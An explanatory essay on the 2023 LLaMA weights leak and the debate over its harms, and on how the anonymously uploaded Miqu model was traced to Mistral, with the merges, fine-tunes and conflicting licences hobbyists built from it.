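The argument about harm began within days of the torrent. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher whose post appeared in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop that the capabilities of these models were largely unknown, so each widely distributed model gave someone another chance to discover something dangerous.

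Defenders of open access replied that more people could now study the model and find its faults. Presser wrote in his notes that people had called the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, dangerous too. Four years later, he wrote, nobody cared about it. He accepted that such technology might become dangerous within ten years. In the interview, he said someone could connect a model to a telephone and have it spend all day trying to trick elderly people into giving out their bank details.

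In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned the prediction about spam. They pointed out that slightly weaker models had been public for years without a documented case of malicious use outside research. They also doubted that the cost of writing held spammers back. Spammers need to find the few people who will fall for the scam, and an unconvincing email helps because anyone who answers it is more likely to be gullible.

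This argument depends on the cost of handling each reply. Suppose a scammer takes $1,000 from each victim and spends $20 on labour for each person who answers. The scam makes money only if more than 2% of those people eventually pay, so the scammer benefits from putting off sceptical people early. If a model can handle the conversation for 20 cents, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and the scammer can afford to send a convincing email that many more people will answer. Narayanan and Kapoor saw this possibility and thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models in both fraud and disinformation, which brings them closer to Ladish than their scepticism about spam suggests.

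They also proposed that if there were still no reports of malicious use after the next few months, people should lower their estimate of the risk. Three months later, Siegel (2023) described in *‘RedPilled AI’* what 4chan users had done with LLaMA. Within two weeks of the leak, they had produced chatbots that made antisemitic claims about world domination. Other chatbots played racist and political caricatures or generated extremely violent stories. Users also shared setup guides that let less skilled people join in.

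Siegel's evidence, mainly posts and screenshots, shows that people made hateful chatbots, but not that the chatbots drew anyone into extremism. Siegel did not know what training the makers had used, so a suggestive prompt alone may have produced some of the results. His article also describes users getting around built-in safety features, but Meta had published only raw models, which had few such features. His warning that such chatbots improve the more people use them does not apply to a downloaded copy, whose weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again.

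Attributing these cases to the leak is even harder. Some of the chatbots that Siegel describes ran on Character.AI, a commercial website, and required no leaked weights. *Runaway LLaMA* describes BasedGPT, a Discord chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. Its maker, the software engineer Alfredo Ortega, ran the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and said he had downloaded it legitimately. If so, he got the weights through Meta's approval process and could have built BasedGPT without the torrent.

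Later evidence supports Ladish's view of what the technology can do more than his view of how much leaked weights matter. In 2024 the researcher Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 people. Personalised messages written and sent entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as messages by human experts. Ordinary spam got 12%. But the researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which anyone could access through a paid service.

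Criminals also had other sources. The sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to them in mid-2023, reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold under the same name and concluded that one used Grok through xAI's hosted service and the other used Mixtral, which Mistral had published deliberately. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported hundreds of publicly accessible installations of open-weight models whose operators had removed the safeguards. Llama variants were common among the models they surveyed, but by then Meta had been publishing Llama weights under permissive terms for more than two years. An installation without safeguards could also be used for crime, but finding one does not show that it was.

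Some experts in VentureBeat's article argued that the leak had changed little. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, noted that LLaMA was smaller than the best commercial models and not dramatically bigger than GPT-NeoX, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. By June the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped create a widely used spam filter, said that spammers had much cheaper ways to write messages. He had a stake in the debate because he ran Together, a company that was building its own open models.

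The benefits are as hard to attribute to the leak as the harms. Stanford's Alpaca is a good example of what access to LLaMA made possible, but its developers worked at the kind of institution Meta meant to approve, and they withheld the trained weights while they talked to Meta. Vicuna's developers at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to their own copy of LLaMA to get a working model. This respected Meta's licence on paper, but users could get LLaMA from the torrent and follow the instructions without Meta's approval.

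Without the leak, fewer hobbyists would have worked on LLaMA in the spring of 2023, and they would probably have had fewer tools. They would not have waited long for a legal alternative. Any harm that depended on the leak must have occurred in the few months before such alternatives appeared, or resulted from the head start those months gave. No documented fraud or phishing campaign clearly meets either condition, although criminals seldom disclose which model they used.

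### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent, Meta released Llama 2 in partnership with Microsoft. The new licence allowed most commercial uses and let people copy, modify and redistribute the weights, provided they followed an acceptable use policy. Companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta also published versions trained for chat and safety, which it had not done with the first model.

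Meta still asked people to fill in a form, but approved users could now legally share copies, so uploading the weights to another site was no longer a leak if the uploader kept to the licence. Llama 3.1 405B did leak in July 2024, when someone published it before Meta did. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source, because the licence forbids some uses.

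Meta was already inclined towards openness before the leak, so the timing alone does not show that the leak caused the change. Meta had presented the first release as a way of "democratizing access", and after the leak it defended the policy and did not tighten it. The Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law noted that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. Meta had also begun training Llama 2 in January 2023, before the torrent, although it could have chosen the licence at any time before the release. The leak may still have influenced that choice, because it showed Meta how many programmers would improve its model for free and that a strict licence did not keep the files out of their hands.

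Competition gave Meta another reason to loosen the licence. Falcon was already available for commercial use, so a second noncommercial licence would have sent businesses to other developers' models. Meta does not appear to have said publicly that the leak influenced its decision. The leak may have strengthened the position of employees who wanted a looser licence, but only internal documents or testimony could show that, and Meta's commercial interests are enough to explain the change.

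## Miqu: how an anonymous upload was identified as Mistral's

In late January 2024, an account with no known owner posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Nobody could check it against the developer's files, as Shawn Presser could check the LLaMA torrent against files from Meta's server. For about four days, hobbyists tried to work out who had made Miqu by running it and looking inside its files. On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, settled most of the question.

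### The upload

An account called miqudev posted files labelled miqu-1-70b "on or about January 28", according to VentureBeat. Second State, which makes software for running models, implies a date two or three days earlier. AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), a digest of Discord chats from 27 and 28 January, covers a long argument about the model, so hobbyists had certainly found it by the 28th.

According to VentureBeat, an anonymous user linked to the files on 4chan the same day. The poster may or may not have been miqudev. 4chan's technology board has a running thread called Local Models General. A commenter on Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* wrote that its users hear of such things days before the press.

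The repository, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, held three GGUF files. The last column here assumes 69 billion weights, the exact size of Llama 2 70B to the nearest billion:

| Quantization | File size | Bits per weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q2_K | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |

The smallest file was slightly too large for one 24 GB graphics card, but two cards could hold the middle file. The upload did not include a 16-bit version, which makers usually release when they want people to build on a model.

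miqudev wrote only a few lines on the model card, which was headed *miqu 70b*. They called it the "first model in the potential series", gave the prompt format as Mistral's, and told users in capitals not to change the settings that track token order. They had tested it only at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits each choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The card listed no maker, training data or licence. A user called mrfakename thanked the uploader on the model's discussion page and asked how they had trained it. Others replied with theories, but miqudev apparently never answered.

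The name also suggested a link to Mistral. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, asked on LinkedIn whether it stood for "MIstral QUantized". But "Miqu" also sounds like the "Miku" in Hatsune Miku, a virtual pop singer whose picture soon appeared in the comments. A leaker, a prankster or Mistral's own staff could have chosen the name for either reason.

### Four explanations

Many people thought miqudev had leaked Mistral Medium. In December 2023 Mistral had opened a paid service with three models. It had already published two of them, but Mistral Medium was closed. According to Willison, the company presented Medium as competitive with GPT-4, and Second State notes that Mistral had described it as a prototype still in testing. An unattributed 70-billion-parameter model with Mistral's prompt format looked like a good match.

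Others suspected distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Someone could have collected thousands of replies from Mistral Medium and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on them. This would have cost far less than building a model from scratch, and the result would have picked up much of Mistral's style. AI News considered both a leak and distillation possible but "not proven either way".

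Mistral might also have released the model itself. Willison recounts that it had posted the Mixtral torrent in December and waited three days before publishing a full explanation. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* report that users suspected another stunt like it.

Finally, the upload could have been a hoax. Anyone could have put Mistral's name on a frankenmerge, as hobbyists call a merged model made by stacking layers.

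Tests of the model could show at most that Mistral had trained it, not whether it was leaked or covertly released, because the weights would be the same either way. People debating the model's origin also tended to treat "Mistral's model" and "a Llama 2 derivative" as alternatives, although Mistral was as free as anyone else to start from Llama 2. One commenter in mrfakename's thread did consider this, and guessed that Mistral had built the model on Llama's design for a quick presentation to investors. The commenter gave its name as "mistral-70b-instruct-alpha01" without citing a source.

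### The prompt format

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. Mistral's format puts a pair of instruction tags around each user message. Users could test the label on the model card, which was not proof by itself, because a model usually answers worse when the markers differ from the ones it was trained on. Miqu worked well with Mistral's format, and a commenter in mrfakename's thread asked who else had recently released a model that used it.

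However, Meta's Llama 2 chat models use the same pair of tags, with an extra pair for general instructions. Anyone distilling Mistral Medium would also have had good reason to copy Mistral's format. The tags made it less likely that someone had relabelled a model trained with different ones, but they could not show whether Miqu was a leak, a distillation or a covert release.

Trying to recover the exact format led to more confusion. In a later discussion, *I managed to get Miqu to give up his real template format*, jukofyork described asking the model which markers it had often seen in training. The model produced a template with line breaks in particular places. The user first removed some of the breaks because the answers improved, then decided the original version was right, and later preferred a third version for programming. A Reddit user got the best results from another template, which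 had no line breaks.

Miqu's replies about its own training are poor evidence, because a model can generate a plausible but false answer. Users did establish that Miqu was sensitive to a single space or line break.

### Architecture and tokenizer

Some early analysis was wrong. A user called nisten printed statistics for the weights and announced on X that Miqu had the architecture of Mixtral, "even though it says llama". Mixtral is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative sub-networks and a small component called a router chooses which of them process each token. Nisten soon called this a false alarm and described Miqu as a "frankenstein" with duplicated layers and widened weights.

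The measurements probably have a simpler explanation, which is that Nisten compared an ordinary model of Llama 2 70B's size with one built to Mistral 7B's dimensions. Nisten had counted 80 layers and found tables two or four times as large as expected. Llama 2 70B also has 80 layers, and it is twice as wide as Mistral 7B or one of Mixtral's experts. Doubling one side of a table doubles the number of weights, and doubling both sides quadruples it.

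Someone else in mrfakename's thread suggested that Miqu was a mixture of seven 11-billion-parameter experts, fine-tuned on text from Mistral Medium. Another user asked whether the GGUF file contained a router. A mixture of experts needs a router, which has its own weights, so they would have to be in the file. The file had no router, which ruled out this explanation.

llama.cpp uses the architecture label "llama" for Mistral's models too, so the label in the file was less informative than nisten assumed. The model's dimensions were better evidence. Mistral had published no model with these dimensions, so a prankster could not have made Miqu by lightly altering Mistral's public weights. Miqu was almost certainly either derived from Llama 2 70B or newly trained with the same dimensions at great expense.

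Miqu used a tokenizer in the style of Llama 2's, which was a reason to doubt that Mistral had trained the model from scratch. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B both have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, but the tokens differ. During training, a model learns a separate set of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If a developer swaps the vocabulary, token 5,000 may stand for a different piece of text, and the model has to relearn much of what it learned before. Developers who continue training someone else's model therefore usually keep its tokenizer.

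Miqu's architecture and tokenizer were good evidence that it descended from Llama 2. At the time, this seemed to support the theory that an outsider had made Miqu by distillation, but it was equally consistent with Mistral having built the model from Llama 2, since the architecture and tokenizer gave almost no evidence of who had done the later training.

### The context settings

The setting that miqudev told users not to touch belongs to rotary position embedding, or RoPE, the method Llama models use to keep track of word order. The model arranges some of the numbers for each token in pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. In Llama 2, pair i turns by this many radians per token:

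angle per token = b^(−2i/128), where i runs from 0 to 63

The base, b, is 10,000 in Llama 2 and 1,000,000 in Miqu. Under the formula, pair 32 rotates by one over the square root of b radians per token, so it completes a full turn every 628 tokens in Llama 2 and every 6,283 in Miqu. Slower rotation makes it easier to tell distant positions apart in a long text.

Anyone can type a new RoPE base into a GGUF file, but the weights also have to suit it. Meta had trained Llama 2 on passages of up to 4,096 tokens, while miqudev wrote that Miqu had been trained on up to 32,000. If Miqu handled long documents properly with the new base, somebody had trained it much further on long texts. That was evidence against a quick hoax and made a fine-tune on a few thousand chat replies less likely.

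Miqu's context settings also resembled Mistral's. The Mixtral torrent had "32kseqlen" in its name, and on the same weekend as the Miqu debate, Discord users were discussing why Mistral had raised the base in one of its 7-billion-parameter models. Meta had also raised the base in its programming models. According to jukofyork, Meta's CodeLlama-70B was the only other Llama 2 derivative with Miqu's base of 1 million, but Meta's smaller Code Llama models had used the same base since August 2023. The settings therefore suggested a well-equipped developer, perhaps Mistral, but an outsider with enough hardware could have chosen them too. They did not indicate whether Mistral had intended the leak.

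### Comparing answers with Mistral's service

Hobbyists could try Mistral Medium on Perplexity Labs, a demonstration site run by the search company Perplexity. On 30 January a user called Teortaxes posted a comparison between its answers and Miqu's. *Mistral Medium leak confirmed* (Demirkol, 2024) reproduces the post, in which Teortaxes was "100% convinced" that the two were the same model. Teortaxes argued that a prankster might have taught a model the standard puzzles, but was unlikely to have also trained it to phrase its Russian answers the same way as Mistral Medium.

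This is a good argument against a hoax. It is a weaker argument against distillation, because a model trained on another's answers learns to imitate its wording. The imitation should be closest on questions like those in the training set, which for most hobbyists would have been mainly English.

A model that imitates another is unlikely to reproduce long passages of its output word for word. Suppose both models always choose their most probable next token and agree on 95% of tokens. If each choice is independent, the chance that they agree for 100 tokens in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At 99% agreement, it is about 37%. Quantization also changes some choices, so even a leaked copy would not always match the original. At the temperature of 1 that miqudev recommended, sampling is random enough that a model seldom gives the same long answer twice.

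Teortaxes's post does not say how many questions the two models answered or how often they disagreed. A few matches picked from many attempts would be much weaker evidence than the same number from a list of questions fixed in advance. The comparison also could not show that Miqu was the same model as Mistral Medium, because two versions from one company, trained on the same example conversations, may well phrase things the same way. Still, of the informal tests, this one came closest to showing that Mistral had made Miqu.

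The puzzles were poor evidence of Miqu's origin. Second State asked how many apples someone has if they have 5 today and ate 3 last week. Even the smallest Miqu file answered correctly, while Mistral 7B did not. Among the open models Second State had tried earlier, only Mixtral had answered correctly. A correct answer shows some ability, but any competent developer could have produced a model with that ability.

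Miqu's good French was another hint that it came from Mistral. *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, a set of recompressed copies, describes Miqu as probably the best 70-billion-parameter model its creator had used, "especially as a French speaker". A French company might well train on more French text, but distillation could also pass on some of that fluency.

### Benchmark scores and the GPT-4 headlines

High scores made a crude merge less likely and were the main reason the press took an interest. On 31 January a user named anton reported that Miqu ranked just below Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to two-part questions. It also solved about 61% of the programming problems in HumanEval, anton reported. In anton's view, the scores raised the question of whether the leak was real. Similar scores are only weak evidence of a shared origin, since unrelated models of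 similar quality also score alike.

The comparison with GPT-4 rested on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding in which a model reads a short, tense dialogue and rates how strongly one of the characters feels several emotions. According to The Decoder, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral on most community tests and Mistral Medium on some, and it beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, which VentureBeat identifies as EQ-Bench. Demirkol later described the results using the plural "others", although the GPT-4 comparison came from a single test.

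Results for broader knowledge and programming were less flattering. AI News' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint* gives Miqu 74 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It gives the EQ-Bench score as 84.5 in one place and 83.5 in another. The GPT-4 figures for MMLU and HumanEval below are the ones OpenAI published in March 2023:

| Test | What it measures | Miqu | GPT-4 |
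|---|---|---:|---:|
| EQ-Bench | Emotions in dialogue | 83.5 or 84.5 | Slightly higher |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 74% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | About 61% | 67% |

Miqu got 26% of the MMLU questions wrong, nearly twice GPT-4's 13.6%. Testers may have used different prompts for the two models, and Miqu's compression probably lowered its score. Even so, these results do not support a general claim that Miqu was close to GPT-4.

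A slightly higher EQ-Bench score, 84.89, belongs to *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, a fine-tune that a hobbyist made from a converted copy of Miqu. Miqu itself did not stay near the top of the EQ-Bench ranking. In *Update README.md*, david-infinimol later claimed eighth place for another derivative and listed both Miqu and Mistral Medium among the models it had beaten.

The headline that Slashdot took from VentureBeat was also wrong to call the model new and open source. Mensch had described it as old, and Mistral had not released it under any licence. He had also confirmed nothing about its performance, although AI News wrote that he "confirmed these results". One Slashdot commenter who had tried Miqu found it a "middle of the road 70b model" that refused too many requests. The maker of the recompressed copies thought it had little censorship, which suggests that such impressions depended heavily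 on what people asked for.

VentureBeat also took Mensch's "stay tuned" remark as a hint that Mistral was training a model at least as good as GPT-4. That guess proved more accurate. Mistral released Mistral Large on 26 February, and Willison judged it clearly in GPT-4's class, though perhaps not better. But Mistral Large was a different model, so its quality isn't evidence of Miqu's.

### Mensch's statement

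Mensch wrote on X on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had trained and "distributed quite openly". To start working quickly with a few selected customers, the company had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it got access to its whole computing cluster. He said the pretraining had finished on the day Mistral 7B came out, and the company had made good progress since.

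Mistral 7B came out on 27 September 2023, about ten weeks after Llama 2, so the retraining took no longer than that. Mensch called it "pretraining", which suggests a much longer run on much more text than an ordinary fine-tune. Researchers later compared the models' weights statistically and confirmed that Miqu was derived from Llama 2.

The post did not mention Miqu by name, but an account in Mensch's name also proposed an edit to miqudev's model card, jokingly asking for attribution, which tied his statement to those files. The model was both a Mistral leak and a Llama 2 derivative, as different hobbyists had suspected.

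Mensch's word is the only evidence that rules out a covert release. A caption in Demirkol's article suggests that Mensch's relaxed response made people wonder whether Mistral had leaked the model on purpose. The publicity was certainly useful to the company, but a four-month-old prototype built on a competitor's weights would have been an odd choice for a stunt, and the lack of a 16-bit file fits the story of a careless customer. A commenter under *Might consider attribution*, the page for Mensch's edit, wrote that Mistral had given some partners a quantized version and that the smaller files might be recompressed copies of it. The commenter gave no source, but this would explain why miqudev had no higher-precision file to post.

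Mensch also left open how Miqu was related to Mistral Medium, which he did not mention. AI News nevertheless called Miqu a confirmed early checkpoint of Mistral Medium, and Demirkol's headline announced a confirmed Mistral Medium leak. Second State wrote more carefully that many people took the post as a subtle confirmation. The similar answers and the MT-Bench result make a close relationship likely. Mistral could have kept training Miqu until it became Mistral Medium, or it could have trained a new model for the paid service, reusing the conversations on which it had trained Miqu. Outsiders would need the original Mistral Medium's weights to tell which happened, and Mistral does not appear to have published them.

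Demirkol describes the leak as accidental, but "over-enthusiastic" does not mean accidental. Whoever ran the miqudev account uploaded three files, tested the settings and wrote instructions for users. That person may not have been the customer's employee, who could have passed the files to someone else. After Mensch's post, a user writing under the heading *Ethical issue(s)* asked for the model to be removed unless the uploader explained where it came from. The replies contained jokes and promises to upload it again, but no explanation.

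Mistral has not publicly named the employee or the customer, and there is no public record of a dismissal, lawsuit or other penalty. Mensch said the leaker worked for a customer, so Mistral had probably identified the customer by then, perhaps from the watermark.

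## Miqu: what hobbyists built from it and how Mistral responded

By the time Mensch explained where Miqu came from, hobbyists had overcome the main obstacle to building on it, which was that miqudev had posted only quantized GGUF files. llama.cpp could run these files, but the usual programs for fine-tuning and merging required a folder of 16- or 32-bit weights arranged for Hugging Face's Transformers library. That library could not open GGUF files until May 2024.

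### From five bits back to sixteen

A user called 152334H posted a 16-bit version on 30 January, the day before Mensch's statement. Featherless AI, a company that runs models for paying customers, gives the date in its catalogue page *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024). In *miqu-1-70b-sf*, 152334H describes the upload as the 5-bit file, dequantized and rearranged for PyTorch, the software most training programs run on.

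The 5-bit file was the largest of the three leaked files, so it had lost the least detail. Its 48.8 GB come to about 390 billion bits, or 5.7 bits for each of Miqu's 69 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the same model takes up 138 GB.

In this 5-bit format, most weights belong to blocks of 32 that share a scale and an offset, and the file stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 31. The scales, offsets and some tables kept at higher precision account for the other 0.7 bits. A 16-bit number can take more than 60,000 values, but after dequantization the weights in one block still take at most 32 different values. The extra 89 GB restore none of the detail that rounding removed, and only someone with a less compressed copy could provide that detail.

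The converter also had to undo some layout changes. llama.cpp reorders the rows of certain weight matrices in a Llama model to suit how it handles token positions. If a converter leaves them in that order, the resulting model loads normally but produces poor text. 152334H may have been referring to this step when claiming to have rotated the shapes "less wrongly" than an existing conversion by a user called alpindale.

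To check the conversion, 152334H gave the new copy and the 5-bit original the same request, for camp prose about a catgirl. Both answers began with the same 22 words, then diverged when one described a creature "of such enchanting allure" and the other a creature "so enchantingly adorable". They had little in common after that. A correct conversion could easily produce this. Two programs that do the same calculation in a different order get slightly different results, which can be enough to change the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and every later token depends on that choice. But one prompt is too few to rule out small errors in the conversion.

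In a LinkedIn post quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Maxime Labonne recommended the conversion as a good "unquantized version" of Miqu. The file was in an unquantized 16-bit format, but its weights had already been rounded. People then compressed this copy again, so the weights in their versions had been rounded at least twice. One such version on Hugging Face used 4.65 bits per weight, which let Miqu and a 32,000-token conversation fit in 48 GB of graphics memory.

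### What people made

152334H's copy became the starting point for most of the well-known derivatives. The dates in this table are the earliest that Hugging Face and Featherless AI show for each model, so some may be a few days older:

| Model | Online by (2024) | How its maker produced it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---:|
| miqu-1-120b | 6 February | Repeated Miqu's layers | 120 billion |
| Senku-70B | 6 February | Trained Miqu further | 69 billion |
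| miquliz-120b | 7 February | Interleaved Miqu with lzlv | 118 billion |
| miquliz-120b-v2.0 | 11 February | Same two models, new version | 120 billion |
| Midnight Miqu v1.0 | 29 February | Blended Miqu with Midnight Rose | 69 billion |
| miqu-1-103b | 2 March | Repeated Miqu's layers | 103 billion |
| Midnight Miqu v1.5 | 11 March | Combined v1.0 with Tess | 69 billion |
| ECE-TW3-JRGL-V1 | 3 April | Merged Senku with Miqu | 69 billion |

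### Senku

Senku, a fine-tune by the hobbyist group Shinoji Research, learned from SlimOrca, a public collection of questions with answers by GPT-4. Shinoji Research's *Senku-70B-Full* includes the training settings. The group used QLoRA, a cheap method that loads the existing model in 4 bits, leaves its weights alone, and trains small additions to them. For each large table W, it trains two narrow tables, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W:

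new table = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here r is the width of the narrow tables and α sets how strongly the addition counts. For Senku, r is 32 and α is 16. An 8,192-by-8,192 table has 67 million weights, but its two narrow tables together have only 524,288. Across a model with Miqu's dimensions, the additions come to about 414 million numbers, or 0.6% of the total.

Shinoji Research needed 152334H's copy more for its layout than for its precision, because the training program compressed the weights to 4 bits as it loaded them. After training, the group added the results to the 16-bit weights and posted the complete model.

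Senku scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench with Mistral's prompt format and 85.09 with the ChatML format. Shinoji Research called it the first open-weight model to "dethrone" GPT-4 on that test. But reports had already put Miqu itself at 83.5 or 84.5, so Senku's best score was only 0.6 to 1.6 points higher. Switching to ChatML also lowered Senku's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 77.18 to 71.04.

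The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, ran the same six tests on 152334H's copy and on Senku:

| Test | What it measures | 16-bit Miqu | Senku |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ARC | School science | 73.04 | 71.50 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 88.61 | 87.88 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 75.49 | 75.20 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 69.38 | 61.96 |
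| Winogrande | Working out what a word refers to | 85.32 | 84.77 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 67.70 | 71.34 |
| **Average** | | **76.59** | **75.44** |

Senku did better than Miqu at maths but worse on average, almost entirely because of TruthfulQA, so the EQ-Bench result doesn't show that the fine-tuning improved Miqu in general. ECE-TW3-JRGL-V1, a merge of Senku and Miqu by two engineering students, scored 83.07 on EQ-Bench, according to Featherless AI's *ECE-TW3-JRGL-V1* (2024). That is below Senku's score and slightly below both scores reported for Miqu.

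### Making a model larger by repeating layers

Wolfram Ravenwolf, who posts as wolfram, enlarged Miqu without any training. He used mergekit, a free program that builds a new model from the layers of existing ones. wolfram, in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, gives the full recipe, which lists three ranges of Miqu's layers: 0 to 40, 20 to 60, and 40 to 80. Miqu's 80 layers have the numbers 0 to 79, and mergekit leaves out the upper number of each range, so every range contains 40 layers:

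| Layers copied from Miqu | Place in the new model |
|---|---|
| 0–39 | First 40 layers |
| 20–59 | Next 40 layers |
| 40–79 | Last 40 layers |

The new model runs each token through Miqu's layers 0 to 39, then a copy of layers 20 to 59, then a copy of layers 40 to 79. Layers 20 to 59 therefore run twice and the 20 layers at each end run once, which makes 120 layers in total. Each layer has about 0.856 billion weights, and the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back have another 0.5 billion, so the model has about 103 billion weights.

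It's surprising that this works, since nobody trained layer 20 to receive the output of layer 39. It probably works because each layer makes a fairly small adjustment to the numbers it receives, so the output of layer 39 is similar enough to layer 20's usual input for the layer to still function. The larger model contains no information that Miqu lacks, but it does more calculation for each token and needs about 50% more memory and time.

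The 120-billion-parameter version uses seven overlapping ranges of 20 layers, each starting ten layers after the last. That makes 140 layers, with layers 10 to 69 of the original appearing twice. The Hugging Face page for *miqu-1-120b* quotes a Reddit user who found the model "slow as Christmas" but good enough that he was considering cancelling his ChatGPT subscription. His one complaint was that it kept apologising after he told it not to. This is weak evidence that repeating the layers helped, because it is one enthusiast's impression rather than a blind test against the 70-billion version.

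For miquliz-120b, wolfram alternated slices of Miqu with slices of lzlv, a hobbyist model of the same dimensions. *miquliz-120b-GGUF* takes its layer ranges from an earlier merge called Goliath. The Miqu slices run from 0 to 16, 17 to 32, 33 to 48, and so on, as if the upper number were part of the range. mergekit excludes that number, so Miqu's layers 16, 32, 48 and 64 are missing from the 137-layer result. This looks like a mistake in the recipe, although the model still ran.

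The Reddit user who had praised miqu-1-120b found miquliz "a lot less coherent", according to Hugging Face's *miquliz-120b*, but wasn't sure whether his prompt was the cause. Version 2.0, which wolfram uploaded on 11 February, soon replaced the first version.

### Midnight Miqu

The most lasting derivative came from sophosympatheia, who made models for role-play and fiction. Midnight Miqu v1.0 blends Miqu with sophosympatheia's earlier Midnight Rose, keeping the same number of layers. Hobbyists had also blended image models after the NovelAI leak, usually by taking a simple average of the weights. For Midnight Miqu, sophosympatheia used SLERP, which treats two sets of weights as directions and moves along the arc between them instead of the straight line. This keeps the weights from shrinking, as they do in a simple average when the directions differ.

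A setting called t controls how far the result moves from Miqu toward Midnight Rose. At 0 it is pure Miqu, and at 0.5 it is halfway between the two. The recipe in Hugging Face's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0* raises t gradually from 0 in the first layers to 0.5 in the middle, then lowers it back to 0 at the end. The average across all layers is about 0.23, so the model is mostly Miqu. sophosympatheia tried three other patterns and disliked a flat 0.5 through the middle, calling that version the "runt of the litter".

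Midnight Miqu v1.5 combined v1.0 with Tess, another Miqu fine-tune. The method, DARE, works out how each model differs from the original Miqu and adds those differences to it. It can also discard some of the differences at random, but the published settings don't include a rate for that. In Hugging Face's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5*, sophosympatheia says the two versions' EQ-Bench scores are virtually the same, but prefers v1.5 because it passed some personal tests that v1.0 failed. The same method gave much worse results with Senku.

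On a later, harder version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Midnight Miqu v1.5 averaged 25.22, compared with 28.82 for 152334H's copy. It scored higher on following instructions (61.18 against 51.82) but lower on maths (2.42 against 10.80). People used Midnight Miqu to write stories, and none of the tests measures how well a model does that.

### Licences for weights they did not own

Miqu came without a licence. On the discussion page of miqudev's repository, one user pointed out that this made the model proprietary by default, and another thought individual use was fine but anything beyond that was not. Makers of derivatives had to decide what to say about licensing on their own pages, and they contradicted one another.

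152334H first released the 16-bit copy under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a work as long as they keep the notice. 152334H later replaced it with a "NOMERGE License", which copies most of the MIT text but changes the permission to "merge" into "NOT merge". It forbids combining the weights with others without permission and bans mergekit by name. Nearly every merge in this section used this copy, and Hugging Face eventually counted 50 merges and 25 fine-tunes of it. Some makers may have had permission or downloaded the weights before the change, but plainly few people took the ban seriously. 152334H was also claiming the right to control copies of a model that Mistral had trained.

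Shinoji Research made a more modest claim, offering only its "diffs", the additions it had trained, under CC-0, which gives up the maker's rights as far as the law allows. Its *Senku-70B* contains only those additions, so users needed a separate copy of Miqu. Vicuna's developers had done much the same with LLaMA in 2023. But Shinoji Research also posted the complete model, including Mistral's weights.

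sophosympatheia's notice said that Midnight Miqu and every other Miqu derivative were "only suitable for personal use". It warned that anyone downloading the model took on whatever legal risk came with leaked weights. sophosympatheia admitted to not being a lawyer and not knowing what they had all got themselves into.

wolfram joked on two of his pages that because of the leaked weights the model "should not be used by anyone", and then argued the opposite. In his view, nobody can own copyright in weights that a machine produces, so nobody can license them or restrict their use. He also argued that models trained on everyone's writing should be free to everyone. On the page for miquliz he wrote only that the model had no licence and that people used it at their own risk.

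One licence file on Hugging Face gives its terms as the "Same License as" miqudev's repository, which had no licence. Students released ECE-TW3-JRGL-V1 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The Korean fine-tune kiqu uses a Creative Commons licence that also allows commercial use, but Featherless AI's *kiqu 70b* warns that such use is at the user's own risk because the base model was leaked. Whether any of these licences has legal force depends on who, if anyone, holds rights in the weights. A user who saw only a later derivative's licence could easily conclude that Miqu was free to use commercially.

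### Mensch's pull request

Mistral does not appear to have publicly asked for Miqu to be removed. Instead, the account in Mensch's name opened a pull request on miqudev's model card titled "Might consider attribution". The repository's history shows that the change was merged. Only someone with control of the repository could accept it, so whoever ran the miqudev account was still checking the repository. The merge is the only known reply to Mistral.

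The repository's history shows that miqudev's model card was 491 bytes before Mistral's chief executive changed it, and it is 8.53 kB in the final version. The other two changes in between only added the larger model files, so the chief executive wrote most of the page.

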